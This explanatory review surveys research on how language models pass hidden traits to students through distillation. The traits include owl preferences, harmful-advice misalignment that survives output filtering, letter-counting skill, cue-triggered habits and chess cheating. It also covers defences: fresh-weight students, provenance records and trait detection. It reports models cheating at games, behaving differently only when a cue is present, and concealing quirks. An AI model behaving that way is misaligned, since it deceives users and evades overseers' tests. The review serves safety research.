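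Suppose a small student's preference rises by 20 percentage points when its teacher is a copy of the same model and by 2 points when its teacher is an unrelated small model. The second gain is one tenth of the first. If the gains for large models are 40 and 4 points, that ratio is unchanged. If they are 40 and 20, it has risen to one half, which would favour convergence. The experiment would need controls for each student, a learning rate tuned separately at each size, and teachers with equally strong preferences.

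No published comparison has this form, and the closest evidence gives convergence little support. In Tang and colleagues' soft-label experiments, transfer between different Pythia models rose early in pretraining but did not increase sharply after that, although pretraining continued to step 143,000. The early rise does not suggest convergence either, because transfer between copies of the same model appeared at about the same time, while the teachers were still becoming able to learn the preference.

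The geometry of word directions may also stop converging once models reach about a billion parameters. Murphy and Brostow found that agreement between model families rose with size up to about that point and then levelled off. If preferences pass through that geometry, transfer between models should level off at around the same size. If transfer kept growing well beyond that size, something other than the geometry of word directions would have to be converging.

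## Hidden tendencies in practical distillation

Developers routinely train language models on text or probabilities from other models. A teacher model can pass a preference, such as a liking for owls, to a student through numbers unrelated to that preference, and the effect is strongest when both are copies of one base model. Developers therefore need to know what a teacher and its student have in common, and whether harmful traits can pass in the same way.

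### What teacher and student share in practice

A developer may train a new version of a model on the outputs of its predecessor. If training continues from the predecessor's weights, the new version has all the predecessor's tendencies before it trains on any outputs. If the developer fine-tuned both versions separately from one pretrained checkpoint, they have the same base model, as in the owl experiment, and the evidence for hidden transfer is strongest. If the developer pretrained the new version from scratch, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.1 mini and nano, it has a different base model from its predecessor and probably different random initial weights, even if the two have similar names.

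A small model usually can't have the same starting weights as a larger relative, because the two have different shapes, but it typically has the same tokeniser and much the same training text. Preferences passed weakly or not at all between relatives of different sizes when students trained on sampled numbers, but they passed in most pairs when students learned from full probabilities. A shared tokeniser makes it easy to train on full probabilities, so developers may well use the method for which a shared start matters least. Kitkana and Arora also note that developers often improve distillation by deriving the student's initial weights from the teacher's, for example by copying some of its layers. The student then shares part of a base model with its teacher, and experiments with complete copies don't show how much it would pick up.

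Training on another developer's outputs usually means training on text alone. The teacher and student normally have no training run in common, unless both companies built on the same open model. Most companies would train on ordinary language, which passes traits between unrelated models more readily than numbers do. Feng and colleagues cite further evidence of this from Shah and colleagues.

### Misalignment through three kinds of distillation

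In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of distilling a misaligned teacher. They made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned chat model on harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as bad medical advice. Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher.

The students trained on harmless requests for advice, criticism, tutoring and summaries. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned from answers the teacher had written. In off-policy distillation, they also received the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. For both methods, another language model first removed any answers that seemed misaligned. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers, and the teacher only scored each token $y$ that the student had chosen:

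$$\log p_T(y) - \log p_S(y)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.4, the score is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gave it 0.1, the score is −0.69, and training makes it less likely.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Llama 3.1 8B students, averaged over four teachers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the untrained student did so 6.7% of the time.

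| Training method | Trained on everyday requests | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

These rates are far above the roughly 10% that Cloud and colleagues found after training on numbers, but the tests differ. Askin and colleagues asked for medical advice, sports advice and criticism, the same kinds of request they had used to misalign the teachers. The everyday training requests also overlapped with the trait, since an answer can pass a filter and still be slightly bad advice.

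Mathematics problems are a cleaner test, and transfer through them was much weaker, even though there were more than six times as many of them. The paper's tables give two different off-policy rates for mathematics, 31.8% and 28.0%. When students learned the teacher's probabilities for reference solutions that the teacher had not written, 21.8% of their answers were misaligned. The baseline for all these figures is the untrained model, and training on mathematics might itself have slightly weakened the students' safety training.

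Inspecting the text would not have stopped the on-policy transfer. In a test with Qwen3-14B, the researchers removed the student's misaligned answers before each update and kept the remaining 80% to 85%. The student still became about as misaligned as it did without the filter.

The student's misalignment depended much more on the teacher that supplied the probabilities than on the model that wrote the text. With a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, 52.8% of the Qwen student's answers were misaligned after training on that teacher's own text, and 51.7% after training on text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. With the sports-summary model as the teacher, the rates were 16.4% with its own text and 12.8% with text from the medical-tutoring model.

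Distillation also worked in the other direction. Aligned teachers brought misaligned students back close to their original rates under all three methods. Askin and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the models had gone through extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

### Capabilities and conditional habits

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student can acquire a skill from unrelated text. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count how often a given letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. This teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. After training on the sampled answers, a student with the same base model reached 44.1%, compared with 26.6% for a control student. When LoRA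 could change only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

The base model could already count letters to some extent, so training may have strengthened an existing ability. To test a new one, the researchers built a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four numbers into four others. No text from pretraining could have described this network, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict its outputs. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions, with all digits removed. The researchers scored predictions $\hat y_i$ of the true values $y_i$ by

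$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, $\bar y$. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. The best linear formula scored 0.27, so the student had learned something about the network that a linear formula misses.

This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A student trained on sampled text scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers. The effect was also weaker for two other random networks.

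Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector at a single layer directly on the prediction task, and it scored 0.39, about the same as the student. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, however, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. These results suggest that hidden transfer can involve more than one steering vector.

In other experiments, students that shared their teacher's base model picked up its habits from number sequences. One teacher showed a particular behaviour only when the prompt contained a certain kind of cue. Its students showed the same behaviour on 23.5% of prompts with the cue and on none without it, so a test that left out the cue would have missed it. Another teacher cheated in a computer chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control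 students.

Dubiński and colleagues tried one student with a different base model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. After training on answers from the letter-counting teacher, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly, so it could learn the task. The experiment covered only one pair of models and used only sampled text, so it is unknown whether training on full probabilities would have transferred the skill.

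The researchers present their results as proof that such transfer can happen and do not claim that it is common in commercial training. Developers would not normally restrict LoRA to the attention layers, for instance, and their datasets are larger and more varied than those in the experiments.

### From numbers to images

Training on text can also change how a model handles pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, every teacher and student started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images. The teachers were prompted to love an animal, colour, pattern, art style or object, and the students trained only on numbers the teachers generated. Afterwards, 53 of the 56 students represented unrelated images as closer to pictures of the teacher's favourite. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between pictures of the favourite and pictures of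 other things in its category.

The researchers then used the students as the part of an image generator that reads the prompt. When the prompt didn't specify which animal to draw, the generator drew the student's animal roughly 4 to 9 percentage points more often than before. It drew favourite colours and art styles at most 0.8 points more often.

A student may learn a different attitude from the one its teacher was told to have, so a developer who knows the teacher's attitude can't be sure what the student's will be. Students whose teacher was told to hate cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students whose teacher was told to love cats and 8% for the original model. But students whose teacher was told to hate the colour crimson rarely named it as their favourite.

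Preferences about pictures can also pass through a visual task. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained teachers to choose pictures of a certain animal, or faces with a feature such as a beard. The teachers then counted geometric shapes in other images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers kept only images for which both the biased teacher and a control teacher counted correctly. Students trained on the biased teacher's numbers chose its preferred animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students did. The teachers and students again shared a base model.

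### Starting the student from new weights

If shared weights help tendencies pass from teacher to student, a developer could try to block them by distilling the teacher into a student with new random weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this as a way to remove unwanted capabilities. Existing unlearning methods train a model not to show a capability, but a little more fine-tuning usually brings it back.

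Researchers trained one model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students, a copy of the bilingual model and a model with random weights, to reproduce the English-only model's outputs. Both learned to match those outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers later trained both students on Korean, the copy learned it quickly, while the other student was about as slow as the English-only model. The students' starting weights therefore affected how easily they learned Korean, even though their outputs had been nearly the same.

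A teacher that had merely learned to suppress Korean gave similar results. Fresh students distilled from it learned Korean more slowly than the teacher relearned it, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the language.

Training a fresh student takes a great deal of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing the damage by distillation:

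$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a new set of random initial weights, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the damage shrinks each weight to 40% of its value and adds 6% of $N$ as noise. More damage made the capability harder to relearn but also took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the capability was as hard for the student to relearn as for a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. This took 60% to 80% of the computing needed for retraining, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

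Lee and colleagues also applied the method to hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking in Gemma 2 2B. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on the MMLU knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average. They think the score fell because they distilled on too little data, 0.015% of the size of the original training corpus.

It is less clear that a fresh start would remove a hidden tendency. In these experiments the teacher had stopped showing the unwanted capability, so its outputs gave the student little to imitate. A teacher that prefers owls or gives harmful advice still has that tendency. A fresh student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on a wide range of text could learn the preference for owls by ordinary imitation, from how the teacher completes sentences about favourite animals. Removing such sentences might not be enough, because soft labels have passed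 preferences between models with different starting weights.

A partly damaged student is also less fresh than the word "noise" suggests. If the old weights are about as large as new random ones, then at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the cosine similarity between the student's starting weights and the teacher's is

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.06^2}} \approx 0.99.$$

In the Gemma experiment $\beta$ was 0, so the researchers shrank every weight by a quarter without changing the direction of the weight vector. A student that starts from these weights may keep much of what lets copies of one base model pass traits to each other. Researchers could test this by distilling a teacher with a hidden preference into students with different amounts of damage.

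The work on subliminal learning raises a stronger objection when the student shares its teacher's base model, because distillation can then pass on the tendency it is meant to leave behind, even through data that looks harmless. Alex Cloud, who worked on both that research and the study by Lee and colleagues, told VentureBeat in 2025 that developers who generate fine-tuning data with a version of the same base model should consider what else that model might pass on. Lee and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, because their method depends on destroying some or all of the old weights.

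### Choosing a teacher from another family

In the same interview, Cloud suggested that developers "use models from different families, or different base models within the same family". He thought using different base models for the teacher and student might be enough to prevent subliminal learning. The advice followed from the evidence at the time, which came mostly from number sequences.

Later results support it for that kind of data. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen's numbers gave a Llama student a much weaker preference for cats than they gave a Qwen student. The failed transfer of letter counting to Nemotron also supports it.

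In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model writes invented words or numbers, and a judge model that prefers one animal scores each attempt. The student receives only the scores. When the judge and student shared a base model, the student picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small. In one typical case, the relative probability of two animals' names differed by only about 7% between students whose judges had different favourites. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in another model family. They also detected none from some judges that shared the student's base model and had learned the preference from different data, so a shared base model was not sufficient.

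The advice offers much less protection for other kinds of training. Ordinary text and soft labels have both passed preferences between different models. The weakest part is the suggestion to use another base within the same family, because models in the same family can usually learn from each other's full probabilities.

Even a large reduction may not be enough if the tendency is dangerous. If a harmful habit would appear in 60% of a student's answers when the teacher shares its base model, and in 3% when the teacher comes from another family, changing the teacher makes the habit 20 times rarer. A student that gives a million answers a day would still show it 30,000 times a day.

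A family name is also an unreliable guide to what two models share. According to the VentureBeat article, a trait would pass between GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1, but Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between them.

### What records of origin can establish

With an accurate record of base models, developers could identify teachers and students that come from the same checkpoint and examine those pairs most closely. Outsiders can sometimes check such a record, since Tong and colleagues' test matched trained networks to their ancestors.

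Records can also be wrong, as they were for the mislabelled PolyPythia models. Even an accurate record of the training recipe does not identify the finished weights.

A record of who wrote the training data leaves out some of the models that influenced training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes every answer, so the record would list only the student. The judges in Kim and Choi's experiments wrote nothing their students saw, and a teacher can also influence a student by selecting examples from an existing dataset. A useful record would list every model that wrote, scored or selected training data, and show whether the student received text, scores or full probabilities.

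Even a complete record cannot establish whether a tendency passed, because a shared base is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Testing the teacher cannot establish this either. Tang and colleagues trained two sets of teachers that showed about the same preference for bears, one on documents that mentioned the preference at the start and the other on documents that mentioned it at the end. The first set passed on much less of the preference.

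Hatami and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating students after training as well as checking their data. A record of the base model helps. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that compares a student's weights with its base model's and finds which words the difference makes more likely. The method identified nearly every student's trait without access to the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes another way to identify a trait without knowing in advance what to look for.

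Distillation can be used to test a model for hidden quirks. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes distilling a model with a concealed quirk and then questioning the student, which may admit to the quirk. The proposed explanation is that the student learns about the quirk before it learns to hide it. Removing explicit demonstrations of the quirk from the data did not significantly change how often students confessed. One quirk, growing more cheerful as a conversation went on, passed to students through single-exchange conversations, none of which could have shown it.

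Researchers have mostly tried these methods on traits they planted themselves. Searching for words that a weight change makes more likely suits traits such as a fondness for cats or the colour purple, but a general willingness to give harmful advice may not correspond to any single word.
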